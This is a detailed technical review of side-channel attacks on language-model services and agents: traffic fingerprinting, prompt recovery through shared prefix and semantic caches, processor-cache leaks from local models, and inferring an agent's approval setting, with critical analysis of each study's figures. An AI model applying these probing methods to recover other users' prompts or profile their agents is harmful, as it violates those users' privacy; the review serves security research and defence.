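An agent that runs entirely on a provider's servers hides its tool calls from the user's carrier, but the calls still affect the timing of what the user receives. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind NetEcho) studied GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT published in OpenAI's store. One diagram-making GPT sent a written description of the layout, then paused during a slow call to an outside service, and then the browser made several more requests. An image-making GPT sent some text, paused and then produced a large burst of traffic.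 Traffic from plain conversation was much more even.

Their system, AgentPrint, learns these patterns from examples. The researchers chose 50 of the most popular GPTs and prepared 150 prompts for each, designed to make it use its special abilities. An automated browser sent the prompts while the researchers recorded the encrypted traffic. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice, and trained a neural network on 80% of the recordings.

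The results below are F1 scores, which are high only if the classifier finds most of an agent's runs and is usually right when it names that agent. Guessing would score about 0.02.

| Test | Traffic with OpenAI only | All traffic from the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User always chooses one of the 50 GPTs | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| User may choose a different GPT | 0.812 | 0.848 |

The second column is higher because some GPTs sent the browser to recognisable outside sites. The classifier also distinguished five kinds of behaviour, such as generating an image or calling an outside service. The main text gives an F1 score of 0.924 and the appendix gives 0.889, apparently for the same test.

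AgentPrint does not need the length of each token, so the padding and grouping that defeat older attacks on chat would not necessarily stop it. It does need users to send prompts roughly like those in the tests. The researchers excluded short text-only replies, and they acknowledge that an email-writing agent asked a casual health question may answer like an ordinary chatbot, leaving little for the classifier to recognise.

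The test with unfamiliar GPTs was also small. It used 428 recordings, compared with 7,311 of the familiar GPTs, and covered 166 GPTs, while OpenAI's store held more than 755,000 in October 2024. An observer on a real network would see far more unfamiliar traffic, including ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which would cause more false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a record of the agents someone uses reveals their occupation. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and let the observer guess three, so random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time. The observer's guesses included the right group 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 58.9% of the time across all occupations.

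The 69.1% result for 49 real people is based on which agents they said they preferred, not on recordings of their traffic. The method simulates mistakes in recognising agents by randomly swapping entries in a user's ranked list of agents. The experiment therefore supports the link from agents to occupation, but it did not test whether a real person's occupation could be guessed from their encrypted traffic.

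### Recognising a task from calls to the model

Pouryousef and colleagues studied the traffic between agents and their model in teams of two to five agents. The teams worked on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, fixing software bugs, analysing contracts and medical reasoning, with 15 tasks of each kind. Either every agent could talk to every other, or a central planner coordinated them. The observer saw the size, direction and time of each packet going to or from the model, but no addresses and no messages between agents.

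The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of runs identified correctly, with each kind of task weighted equally. Random guessing would score 10%.

| What the observer could use | Every agent connected | Central planner |
|---|---|---|
| All features of the traffic | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Traffic from one agent only | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Timing and order of steps, without sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |

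The researchers kept all repeats of a task together when dividing the data, so the classifier was tested on new tasks of kinds it had been trained on. It identified the kind of task fairly well even from only one agent's traffic. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on one arrangement of agents and tested on the other, which suggests that part of what it had learned was how the team was organised.

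Sizes made a large difference, but some of that may be due to how the researchers chose the tasks. The legal tasks, medical tasks and software problems each came from a different existing collection, and tasks from the same collection tend to share a format and a typical length. The most useful single feature was the amount of data in the larger bursts that the agents sent to the model, which would reflect that format and length.

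Pouryousef and colleagues recognized this problem in their chat experiment, where an observer could identify the kind of request 52% of the time from the size of the user's request alone. They called this a shortcut, since a user can change the length of a request without changing its purpose, and repeated the test using only the replies. For teams of agents, they report no test that leaves out only the agents' requests, so the scores without any sizes, 54% and 59%, are the safer guide to what the workflow itself reveals. But if real contracts are reliably longer than real medical questions, an observer could use that difference too.

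The setup made the observer's task easier in other ways. All the team traffic stayed inside one machine, without the delays or competing traffic of a real network. Every agent used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so differences between models did not confuse the results. Those differences can be large. In the chat experiment, a classifier correctly identified which of ten models had produced the traffic 95.7% of the time. A classifier trained on a team that uses one model might well need new examples if the team switched models.

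The paper's summary reports 2,838 team runs, but its description of the methods reports 3,970 with usable recordings, out of 4,070 that finished. Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain the difference. It matters less because both totals consist of repeats of the same 150 tasks, and the number of distinct tasks limits how far the results generalize. The summary also gives higher maximum accuracies than the detailed results, with 90.7% versus 86% for team tasks and 76.7% versus 67.4% for the six kinds of chat request.

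### Telling misuse from ordinary work

A company might want to watch its employees' agents for misuse without reading their content. Li and colleagues tested 13 existing traffic classifiers for this purpose. They recorded 3,114 agent runs covering 20 tasks, from answering general questions to attacking a deliberately vulnerable website. They removed identifying addresses, so the classifiers had to rely on features such as packet sizes, directions and times.

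All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones. But the test had 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that always answered "harmless" would have been 90.4% accurate. The weakest classifier had exactly that accuracy. It caught three malicious runs, so it must also have raised three false alarms. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

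Attacks on a website were the easiest to catch, because scanning a site and trying to break into it produce distinctive traffic. Four of the classifiers caught nearly all of these attacks but missed every run in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape from a restricted environment. An agent writing a harmful program produces much the same traffic as one writing a useful program, because the difference is mostly in the text, which encryption hides.

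Some classifiers did much better. Deep Fingerprinting, which other researchers designed to recognise websites, detected 17 of the 20 malicious runs with two false alarms, and a related method was 98.1% accurate overall. So there may be a usable signal even in the harder cases, such as repeated attempts to get round a restriction. But with only 20 malicious runs, each one changes the detection rate by five percentage points. If only one run in a thousand were malicious, about 93% of Deep Fingerprinting's alarms would be false at the same detection and false alarm rates.

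The classifiers also had to sort runs into five scenarios: programming and data work, general questions, assessing scientific evidence, operating applications, and misuse. The best was right 72.7% of the time and the worst 43.1%. Always choosing the most common scenario would be right about a third of the time. Across all the classifiers, 35.1% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were mistaken for general questions, probably because both kinds of work consist mostly of searching, reading and writing an answer.

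Li and colleagues retrained eight of the classifiers on only the calls to the model, and accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Without those calls, it fell by 4.3 points. An observer who can identify the model provider's address might therefore do better by ignoring all other traffic, at least with these classifiers.

Identifying individual steps was harder. The same eight classifiers sorted steps into 47 groups, such as searching or writing code, with accuracies between 35.5% and 46.2%. Always choosing "search" would have been right 25% of the time. The researchers also marked where each step began using the agent's own log, which an outsider would not have.

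All these scores might be lower on new tasks. The 3,114 runs came from 659 distinct problems, and the researchers divided the runs at random within each task, so the same problem could appear in both the training and test data, perhaps with a different agent working on it.

### Familiar workflows and new ones

Dangol tested what happens when the workflow is new. Dangol combined sample agents published with the A2A protocol, running on OpenAI and Gemini models, into nine kinds of workflow. Each kind had three combinations of agents, and the experiment recorded 270 runs in total. A classifier that saw only the addresses, sizes, times and directions of the messages identified the kind of workflow correctly 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

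The addresses contributed little here because all the agents sat behind one coordinating program. The classifier did not depend on the fine detail of streamed replies either. When Dangol merged each step's stream into a single observation, the average number of messages per run fell from 376 to 11, but accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. The merged data still showed which agents took part, in what order and how much they sent.

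Dangol then left one combination of agents out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy fell to 18%, and the classifier was always wrong for seven of the nine kinds of workflow, even though the training data included two other combinations of the same kind. In another test, it identified the exact combination, out of 27, as often as it identified the kind of workflow. It had evidently learned to recognise particular combinations rather than the features shared by all workflows of one kind, such as payment workflows.

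The tasks on which Pouryousef and colleagues found 85% accuracy were new only in content, which may explain why their result seems at odds with this one. The agents were still organised in a way the classifier had seen, and accuracy dropped when the organisation changed. In Dangol's test, a new combination meant different agents doing different steps, which alters nearly everything the observer can measure. Classifiers appear to cope much better with new questions than with new procedures.

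A company that handles every invoice with the same agents in the same order is therefore more exposed than a person whose agent makes a new plan for each question. Even so, watching the company's traffic for months would show an observer that a certain pattern recurs, but not that it comes from handling invoices. To label the pattern, the observer would have to run the same agents itself or match the pattern to an event it could see afterwards.

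Recognition can come early enough to be useful. Dangol's classifier was right 37% of the time with the first three-tenths of a run, and it reached its full accuracy by four-tenths. If an observer made as many picks as there are targets, about 67% would be right after a full run (a capture ratio of 0.63) and about 48% after the first fifth (0.41), compared with 11% at random.

Dangol also staged a live race in which an observer watched the first step of a workflow, then tried to claim a scarce item before the workflow's own agent could. Over 100 rounds in each of three versions, the observer won essentially every contest that mattered, while guessing would have won between 17% and 50%. But Dangol built the test so that the first step's traffic depended on the type of workflow. The race is therefore good evidence that a program can act fast enough on the traffic it observes, but it reveals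 little about how often the program would identify a real workflow correctly.

### Why one network observer did no better than chance

In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, the network observer named the topic in 4% of runs, when guessing would succeed in 3.3%. The other studies gave their observers quite different information:

| Study | What the destinations revealed | Labelled examples | Source of sizes and times | List of answers |
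|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Almost nothing | None | Simulated tools | 30 topics |
| Jeong and colleagues | The subject, in many cases | Five, and not essential | Not needed | None for requests |
| Zhang and colleagues | The provider and some outside sites | Over 100 per agent | Real service, over the internet | 50 agents |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Hidden from the observer | Many | Real model, on one machine | 10 kinds of task |
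| Li and colleagues | Hidden from the observer | Many | Real agents, some local services | 5 scenarios |
| Dangol | Very little | Many | Real agents and models | 9 kinds of workflow |

Every successful observer either saw destinations with revealing names or had labelled examples of the traffic it was trying to recognise, and the one that failed had neither. A general-purpose language model could guess the subject from revealing names without extra training. A classifier trained on labelled examples could do well without such names, using the sizes and times of the traffic.

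Real timing and sizes matter mainly for the trained classifiers. Training a classifier on the simulated tools might have raised the 4% somewhat, but it would have had less variation to learn from.

The unsuccessful observer shared two other advantages with the successful ones, choosing from a closed list and receiving one run at a time. These advantages therefore do not explain the difference, but they make the successful results look better than they would on a real network. Zhang and colleagues assume that a user talks to one agent at a time and that the observer can tell when a conversation starts. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can separate one run from the next, and Li and colleagues gave each run its own virtual network so that other runs could not interfere. A carrier watching a busy office would have to separate the traffic of several agents, dozens of browser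 tabs and some video calls before it could use any of these classifiers.

The closed list matters less when the observer can see revealing destinations, since Jeong and colleagues had their observer write out the request freely. It is a serious limit for the other four, and only the AgentPrint study tested traffic from outside the list.

The observers were also answering different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Writing code, debating and searching for papers need different tools and produce different amounts of text, so their traffic differs. Questions about a lease, a divorce and diabetes can each lead to three web searches and an answer of about the same length. Mohammadi and colleagues asked their observer to make the much finer distinction between topics like these.

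Only Jeong and colleagues came close to identifying the subject of a user's request, using site names. The chat experiments suggest that the sizes and timing of replies can also reveal a subject, given enough examples of it. To find out whether that holds for agents, researchers would have to train a classifier on many similar questions that go through the same tools, then test it on new questions.

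## Experiments on shared prompt caches

Most of the network observers needed labelled examples of the traffic they wanted to recognise. A co-tenant, who shares a prefix cache with another customer, instead needs a good guess at the text of that customer's prompt. The co-tenant sends the guess as a probe, and the reply starts sooner only if the cache already holds the same opening text.

### How much time a right guess saves

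Song and colleagues estimate how much time a cache hit saves on an ideal server. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations to process each prompt token. The graphics chip in their example can do 312 trillion operations a second, so each token takes about 0.045 milliseconds. Loading its cached result instead takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a hit saves about 0.45 milliseconds per token.

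Guessing one more word correctly therefore saves less time than the normal variation in a reply's delay. A long match is much easier to detect because, by the same estimate, a match of 10,000 tokens saves nearly half a second on the smaller model and 4.5 seconds on the larger one.

Sun and Xiao found a similar pattern on servers with other requests waiting. A match of 2,048 tokens typically saved 20 to 40 milliseconds, while requests could queue for seconds, and their classifier could not detect the hit. With 7,168 tokens, a single probe was correct roughly 70% to 75% of the time on two machines, compared with 50% by guessing. With 16,384 tokens and a light load, a single probe was almost always enough.

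The easiest target is a long text that the observer already has. In 2024, Song and colleagues built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial service that sent all its users' requests through one account. The observer had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens each, and probed each one once to check whether another user had submitted it. The observer recognised 89% of the submitted documents and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. A law firm's rival could use such a test to learn that the firm was reading the public papers of a particular merger.

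### How many guesses a prompt takes

An observer that doesn't have the text has to search for it. If a medical service puts each patient's answers into a fixed template, for example, the observer must also know the template, including the service's own instructions, because a match has to be exact from the first token.

An attacker who has the template needs more guesses when the answers are more varied. Finding an age from 18 to 90 takes at most 73 guesses, and 37 on average if all ages are equally common. If patients also choose five symptoms from a list of 200, and the form always puts them in the same order, the symptoms alone have about 2.5 billion possible combinations.

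*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a form of this kind. It assumed that an observer could send 5,000 requests a minute and that the cache would keep a prompt for five minutes, which allows 25,000 guesses. That is far more than an observer needs to guess the age field, but enough to try only about one in 100,000 of the symptom combinations in the example.

The observer needs far fewer guesses if they can test one symptom at a time, because the possibilities then add up instead of multiplying, so five symptoms would take at most 1,000 guesses. This depends on how finely the server divides its stored work. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, can match a single token. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, vLLM, another such program, stored work in blocks of 16 tokens, and a block matches only if every token in it is right. If a short answer shares a block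 with the start of the next answer, the observer has to guess both at once.

A list of likely answers helps for the same reason, as it did in Mohammadi and colleagues' test of a simulated cache.

### Why agents' standard instructions matter

Copies of the same agent often begin every prompt with the same instructions and tool definitions, which can run to thousands of tokens. If the developer has published this text, an observer already has it, and a match is long enough to measure. Sun and Xiao point out that a cache hit on this text reveals that somebody has used the agent, and roughly when. If only a few colleagues share the cache, that might be enough to track when one of them is working.

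Identifying the user's question is much harder. The observer can use the standard instructions as a template, but they don't make the question easier to detect. Once the instructions are in the cache, every probe that opens with them gets the same speedup, whether or not its guess at the question is right. A correct guess adds only the time saved on the question's own tokens. For a ten-token question about a lease, the ideal saving on the 70-billion-parameter model is about 4.5 milliseconds. The observer would also have to guess anything that comes before the question, such as the working folder in Codex.

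An agent that re-sends its history every round begins each request with the same text, so the user's question probably stays in the cache while the task runs. This would give an observer more time to guess the question than a single chat message would.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

The best-known attacks date from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers mostly ran them on their own servers, using software versions that have since been replaced. Commercial providers have also limited sharing between customers since then. The results now mainly show what an observer could do under favourable conditions.

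*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that used the order of replies instead of measuring tiny time savings. When several requests were waiting, SGLang first served the one with the longest match in its cache, so a guess that was right by just one more token than the others moved ahead of them. PromptPeek mixed guesses with filler requests that were almost certain to be wrong, which made a change in the order easy to see. A language model on the observer's own machine generated likely next tokens to guess.

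The researchers ran the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one graphics chip and tried to recover three kinds of prompt. In one test, the observer knew nothing about the prompt, while in another it knew the template and had to recover only the user's additions.

| Kind of prompt | Fully recovered, nothing known | Fully recovered, template known | Average guesses per prompt, nothing known | Average guesses per prompt, template known |
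|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks to fill in | 56 of 180 | 170 of 180 | 4,843 | 3,115 |
| Role for the model to play, then a request | 120 of 153 | 151 of 153 | 1,502 | 1,234 |
| Instruction, then a text | 899 of 1,000 | 997 of 1,000 | 2,183 | 948 |

Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95% when the attacker had no prior knowledge and 99% when the attacker knew the template, but these rates count partial recoveries as successes. For the templates with blanks, knowing the template raised the rate of full recovery from 31% to 94%.

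A few difficult words account for many of the guesses. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but one token in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 without background knowledge and 24 with it. Names and other unusual words are hard for a language model to predict, and they are often the private part of a prompt. In a third test, the observer knew the user's text and wanted the developer's template. Each token took only 18 to 59 guesses on average, because templates consist largely of common words in familiar patterns.

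In one of the paper's examples, the observer recovered a user's sex, age, weight and height with 60 guesses, not counting filler requests. On a server that handled 16 requests at a time, the method needed more than 16 fillers before each batch of guesses and more than 16 after it. Wu and colleagues sent one guess per batch in this test, so 60 guesses would require at least 2,100 requests in total. A provider that watched for unusual activity would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

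Wu and colleagues also measured costs with only one other user on the server. In a separate test, the attack worked about equally well with up to 200 users. Beyond that, it recovered less and less of each prompt because new requests pushed older ones out of the cache. But each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users sent less than one request a second in total. A popular service would be far busier, though it would also have many more machines. They did not test the attack on a public cloud, where an observer's guesses might never reach the machine that holds the other customer's prompt.

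### Why Song and colleagues could measure each guess ten times

Song and colleagues did use the delay itself, targeting the hidden instructions that a developer had written for a chatbot that also ran on SGLang. They trained a language model to suggest the next token, using a public collection of over 350,000 computer-generated instructions after setting aside 200 as targets.

With a single measurement, the classifier detected 88% of one-token hits but also mistook 10% of misses for hits. That error rate is too high for a search, because an observer who tested all 73 ages in the medical form would expect about seven false hits besides the true one. With ten measurements per guess, the classifier detected 99% of hits and the false positive rate fell to 0.3%, or about 0.2 expected false hits for the whole list.

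The observer could repeat the measurement because the chatbot added its instructions to every message. The observer could clear the cache by sending unrelated requests, send the chatbot an ordinary message so that the server stored the instructions again, and then retest the same guess. An observer can't repeat the measurement this way for a stranger's private question, because only the stranger can send it again.

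The attack identified tokens with a reported accuracy of 89%, using an average of about 111 requests per recovered token. That figure equals 5.57 guesses, with ten measurements of each guess and ten of a deliberately wrong alternative, so it seems to exclude the requests used to clear the cache. Clearing took about five seconds each time. If every measurement needed its own clearing, recovering one token would take more than four minutes.

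The 89% is also a per-token rate, and the attack recovered only the beginning of most prompts. In its 100 best results, it recovered an average of 11.6 tokens, roughly half a sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. Song and colleagues gave up on a token after 80 attempts, and they attribute most failures to the model that suggested guesses, not to the timing measurements. Today's models would probably suggest better guesses, but they would still have trouble guessing a stranger's name.

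### Filling in a known form

Zheng and colleagues' medical form had six fields: age, sex, earlier illnesses, symptoms, how long the symptoms had lasted, and the kind of advice the patient wanted. They calculated that it could be completed in more than 2 × 10⁴² ways. The observer knew the template and learned from about 16,000 records, drawn from real patient-doctor conversations, which answers tend to go together. It then worked through the form field by field.

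The form suited the attack because it filled unused space in the illness and symptom fields with placeholder text, which helped keep different fields out of the same block. In a separate timing test with four fields, the classifier correctly identified which fields matched at least 97% of the time once it had enough training measurements.

The table gives the results for 400 test patients under limits on time, request rate and memory. Half of the patients came from the same collection as the observer's records, and ChatGPT generated the other half. The methods differ only in how they choose the next guess.

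| Method of guessing | Earlier illnesses right | Whole form right |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from known answers | 45.5% | 8.0% |
| Simple statistical model of whole fields | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| Probabilities of individual words | 62.0% | 9.5% |
| Specially trained language model | 0% | 0% |

The paper's summary of its contributions reports the 62% and the 12.5% together, although they come from different methods. The first row may be the most informative, because even random choices from known answers recovered the illness field in nearly half of the cases. Most of the success therefore came from having a list of plausible answers. That list was probably unusually good for the half of the patients who came from the observer's own collection. The language model generated so many variants that it ran out of time.

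Without the limits, guessing individual words recovered the whole form for 49% of patients. But it took an average of about 500,000 requests and nearly 22 hours per patient, and a five-minute cache would have dropped the prompt long before then. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the attack doesn't reveal whose form it has recovered. An observer would learn that somebody on the server is a 33-year-old man with diabetes, which is of little use without knowing who he is.

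### Caches that match by meaning

An attacker probing a semantic cache doesn't need to guess a prompt's exact words, because the cache returns a stored answer to any sufficiently similar question. Hits are also very easy to detect, because a stored answer comes back in a fraction of a second, while a new one can take several seconds.

Song and colleagues tested whether an observer could confirm a link between a named person and an illness. The victim asked a chatbot to write an agenda for a meeting about a patient's treatment, and could phrase the request in many ways. The observer had a name and an illness in mind, and sent the same request in up to five different wordings.

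| What the victim had asked about | Observer finds a match, one probe | Observer finds a match, five probes |
|---|---|---|
| That person and that illness | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| That person, another illness | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Another person, that illness | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Something unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The paper reports an average false positive rate of 5.6% for five probes, but unrelated requests make up half of that average and lower it. Attributing the wrong illness to the right person is a more worrying mistake, and with five probes the observer made it in 15% of the cases where it could. A semantic cache tolerates more variation in wording than a prefix cache, so it can't always distinguish a request about diabetes from one about asthma.

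Zheng and colleagues tried a similar attack on questions to a legal advice service, with about 30 test questions in each of 13 areas of law. The observer found a close enough question for every test question about traffic accidents but for only 43% of those about infringement. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many probes the observer needed or how often it found a match by mistake, so the scores don't show whether the search would be practical.

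### What other customers' requests do to the signal

All these timing attacks depend on how steady the server's response times are. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this on a vLLM server that ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU and served real users throughout. Each test compared a request whose opening was cached with one whose opening was not. Automated workers then added extra requests in the background.

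One of the two main measures is the effect size, also called Cohen's *d*, which is the average time a cache hit saves divided by the typical spread of response times. If a hit saves 7.8 milliseconds and response times typically vary by 10 milliseconds, the effect size is 0.78. If the hit saves the same amount but the spread grows to 37 milliseconds, the effect size falls to 0.21.

| Background workers | Effect size | Pairs in which the cached request was faster |
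|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63.3% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61.0% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 58.7% |

Nearly all of the loss came with the first two workers. The later differences are too small to distinguish from chance with 12 runs per row. The cache was still producing hits, so the most likely explanation is that waiting and scheduling made response times less predictable.

The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss. It is 0.5 if timing reveals nothing and 1 if every hit is faster than every miss. Abu Bakar used it in a different experiment of 120 runs, where the extra requests came in bursts. With no extra requests, the AUROC was 0.650. It fell to 0.531 when the extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the probing time, then rose to 0.574 when they were almost constant.

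A steady load may do less damage than an intermittent one because it slows both requests in a pair by about the same amount, whereas a burst may slow only one. The effect size correlated more strongly with variation in the number of simultaneous requests (−0.42) than with the share of time with any extra requests (−0.11), which supports this explanation. But Abu Bakar could not see the server's internal scheduling, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The partial recovery also appeared in a repeat experiment that alternated between three levels of load, so a change in ordinary traffic during the day is less likely to have caused it.

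Ordinary traffic mattered, though. With no extra requests, the effect size was only 0.30 in the 120-run experiment, compared with 0.78 in the earlier one. Abu Bakar ran the 120-run experiment later in the day, when the server's real users may have been busier. An observer could do much better at a quiet hour, so a provider should not count on a busy server for protection.

The drop also appeared when vLLM ran across two machines, where the effect size fell from 3.42 to 0.51. In two pilot tests with SGLang, the effect size instead rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on one chip and from 0.36 to 0.47 on two, but neither change was statistically significant. SGLang shared its hardware with the live vLLM server, so the pilots had no quiet condition for comparison. They therefore do not show how load affects SGLang, the software that Song and colleagues attacked.

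Abu Bakar's main server accepted at most 4,096 tokens per request, so these results come from fairly short matches. A hit on an agent's much longer instructions would save more time and should be easier to detect under the same load.

### Why repeating a probe may not help

An observer with an unreliable measurement would naturally want to repeat it. Abu Bakar calculates how much this helps if the observer takes a majority vote. Let *p* be the chance that one measurement gives the right answer. With three measurements, the vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

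*P* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With no added load, the cached request was faster in 79% of pairs. If the measurements are independent, taking the majority result of three would identify the cached request about 89% of the time. With two background workers, the cached request was faster in 63.3% of pairs, and a majority of three would be correct about 69% of the time. More measurements improve accuracy further, but slowly when the rate for a single pair is close to 50%. At the worst point in the burst experiment, that rate was 52.5%, and even nine measurements would raise accuracy only to 56%.

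The formula assumes that the measurements are independent and that each one tests the same thing. Sun and Xiao's point about the first probe undermines this for a real observer, because once that probe has filled the cache, every later one gets a hit. Abu Bakar's calculation avoids this problem because an experimenter can make sure that each pair starts with text that isn't in the cache.

For a real observer, a majority vote could be less accurate than a single probe. Suppose nobody else has sent the guessed text, and the observer correctly tells a hit from a miss 79% of the time. The first probe is a miss, but it puts the text in the cache, so the second and third probes are hits. With a majority vote of the three, the observer would wrongly conclude that another customer had sent the text about 69% of the time, compared with 21% using the first probe alone.

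Sending all the probes at once doesn't solve the problem either. Sun and Xiao sent eight almost simultaneously, and in nearly every trial each machine computed the text only for the first probe it received. The observer got an average of fewer than two useful probes with two machines and about two to three with four.

Repeating a probe does improve accuracy if another customer supplies a new case each time. When Sun and Xiao gave each probe its own victim and its own 7,168-token text, combining 32 probes raised accuracy from 70–75% to 95–99%. An observer could come close to these conditions by probing for an agent's standard instructions, which many people send every day, and waiting for the cache to drop them before each new probe. This would show how often people use the agent. If someone asks a question only once, the observer usually gets one useful probe per guess on each machine. On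 Abu Bakar's server with two background workers, a single comparison gave the correct result only 63% of the time.

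## Experiments on shared processors and graphics chips

A provider can stop customers from probing one another's prompts by giving each customer a separate prefix cache. But the customers' programs may still run on the same chip, where they affect each other's speed even if they never exchange requests.

### How one program slows another

A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories because fetching it from main memory takes much longer. These memories are also called caches, but they hold data from any program, not just language models. One desktop processor in the experiments below has a 48-kilobyte cache, divided into 64 sets of 12 slots. Each slot holds 64 bytes, and the address of a piece of data determines which set it can occupy.

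An observer's program can fill a cache set with its own data, wait, and then read that data again. If another program has used an address in the same set in the meantime, the processor may have removed some of the observer's data to make room, which makes the second read slower. The observer learns only that another program probably used one of the many addresses that share the set, and doesn't see that program's data.

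Graphics chips can leak information through a simpler effect. When two programs share a chip, it may alternate between them, so a short calculation that one program keeps repeating takes longer while the other is busy. An observer who times these repetitions learns when the other program was working and for how long.

The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) notes that these attacks require the observer to run code on the same hardware. Someone who can only send prompts to a model service can't do that.

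### Recovering a local model's answers

Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, tested whether a program on someone's computer could reconstruct what a language model running on the same computer writes. (Weiss also led the earlier work on token lengths in encrypted chat.)

Software turns a model's output into text by looking up each token's number in a table. This normally happens on the main processor, even if the model runs on a graphics chip. Each token's entry has its own address, so the lookup affects a particular cache set.

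If each entry takes up 32 bytes, tokens 0 and 1 share the first cache set, tokens 2 and 3 share the second, and the pattern starts again at token 128. About 500 tokens then share each set with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and about 2,000 with a vocabulary of 128,000. The measurements are also noisy, and a classifier identified the correct token from a single lookup less than 1% of the time.

A sequence of lookups reveals much more than a single lookup, because only some of the possible texts make sense. Weiss and colleagues sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn sequences of groups into text. They used another language model to judge whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original or, for code, did the same job. The ranges below cover two computers and two widely used software libraries.

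| Kind of answer | Model (vocabulary) | First 32 tokens | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Phi-3-mini (32,000) | 55–62% | 84–87% |
| General chat | Llama 3 (128,000) | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | Phi-3-mini | 64–85% | 90–93% |
| Medical advice | Llama 3 | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Code | Phi-3-mini | 85–90% | 88–96% |
| Code | Llama 3 | 50–82% | 49–87% |

The judge sometimes accepted poor reconstructions. One answer compared the symptoms of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Its reconstruction was about bacteria and fungi but kept the words "fatigue" and "sleep problems", and the judge counted it as a success. Such lenient scoring may also help explain why whole answers usually scored higher than their openings, since a longer text has more chances to convey the general subject. On a stricter test, which required a similarity score of at least 0.9, the best result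 for openings was 45% on general chat and 63% on medical advice.

The test also made the observer's job easier, because for most of these scores the researchers recorded lookups of individual tokens and then matched the recordings to existing answers instead of watching a model write. Success on the openings of general chat fell to 38% with Phi-3-mini and 32% with Llama 3 on a newer laptop processor, which fetches more data in advance and so disturbs the cache more.

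The main processor and the graphics processor on Apple's chips share a cache, which gives attackers another way to spy on a model. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary program on an M1 chip to detect which entries a model read from its table of token data. Given a list of 1,000 diseases, the program identified the one in the user's prompt 76% to 78% of the time, or 92% to 93% if it could also use the graphics processor. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

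That attack would probably fail on a typical agent's prompt. The observer sees all the prompt's lookups at once, sorted into 128 or 256 groups, and looks for a disease whose tokens fall in the groups the model used. A prompt with thousands of varied tokens would use nearly every group, so nearly every disease would match. Output tokens avoid this problem because the model writes them one at a time, and Xu and colleagues recovered 71% to 89% of them. But they tested only two small models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, and the observer had a copy of the model to help choose between possible tokens.

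### Why long-running agents are more exposed

The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* depends on the lookup table staying in the same place in memory. Restarting the model's software moves the table, so the observer has to learn the new layout by sending its own prompts to the model and recording cache activity while the model answers. On one laptop, this took six minutes with about 250 specially designed prompts, or three hours with about 7,650 ordinary-looking ones.

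Training the text-reconstruction system took up to six hours for the opening of an answer and up to four days for the rest. A chatbot that someone opens for ten minutes is therefore a poor target, but a personal agent may run for days, working with its user's email and files. The agent's tool calls are also model output, so the search terms in them would usually pass through the same lookup.

Weiss and colleagues tested the full attack on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, running with Phi-3-mini. The attack succeeded on 30% of openings, compared with 62% in the matching controlled test. The 30% figure is the most realistic in the study, but the training and test prompts were general chat questions from the same collection. The experiment doesn't show how well an observer could recover tool calls or the contents of private files.

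The observer's program does not need administrator rights, but it must run on the same processor core as the lookup. This is possible on many computers because each core can run two programs at once. The program also needs permission to send prompts to the local model. Ollama, a common program for running local models, accepts requests from any program on the computer by default.

### Inferring an agent's approval setting

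An agent's operator may want to hide whether the agent asks a person for approval before consequential actions, such as deleting a file. An attacker who knew which agents act without asking could target them with malicious instructions hidden in web pages. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another user of the same graphics chip could work out which of two approval settings an agent was using.

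The agent used a mixture-of-experts model, which selects a few of its many small networks, called experts, for each token. The instructions in the prompt influence this selection, even if the server processed them earlier and stored the results. In the software the researchers attacked, each selected expert ran as a separate piece of work, so using more experts tended to take longer. The observer timed its own calculations to estimate how long the agent's model had been busy, then compared this estimate with reference timings for the same task under each setting.

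In the main test, the observer identified the setting with 94% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. It was still right 89% of the time on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so the decisions alone would not have revealed the setting.

The observer had a great deal of help:

- It had the same model and the exact wording of both settings, and could run them on the same chip to collect reference timings.
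- It knew the task, the order of the requests and which requests came from the same deployment, so that it could average two measurements.
- The agent handled one request at a time, and no third customer's workload was running.
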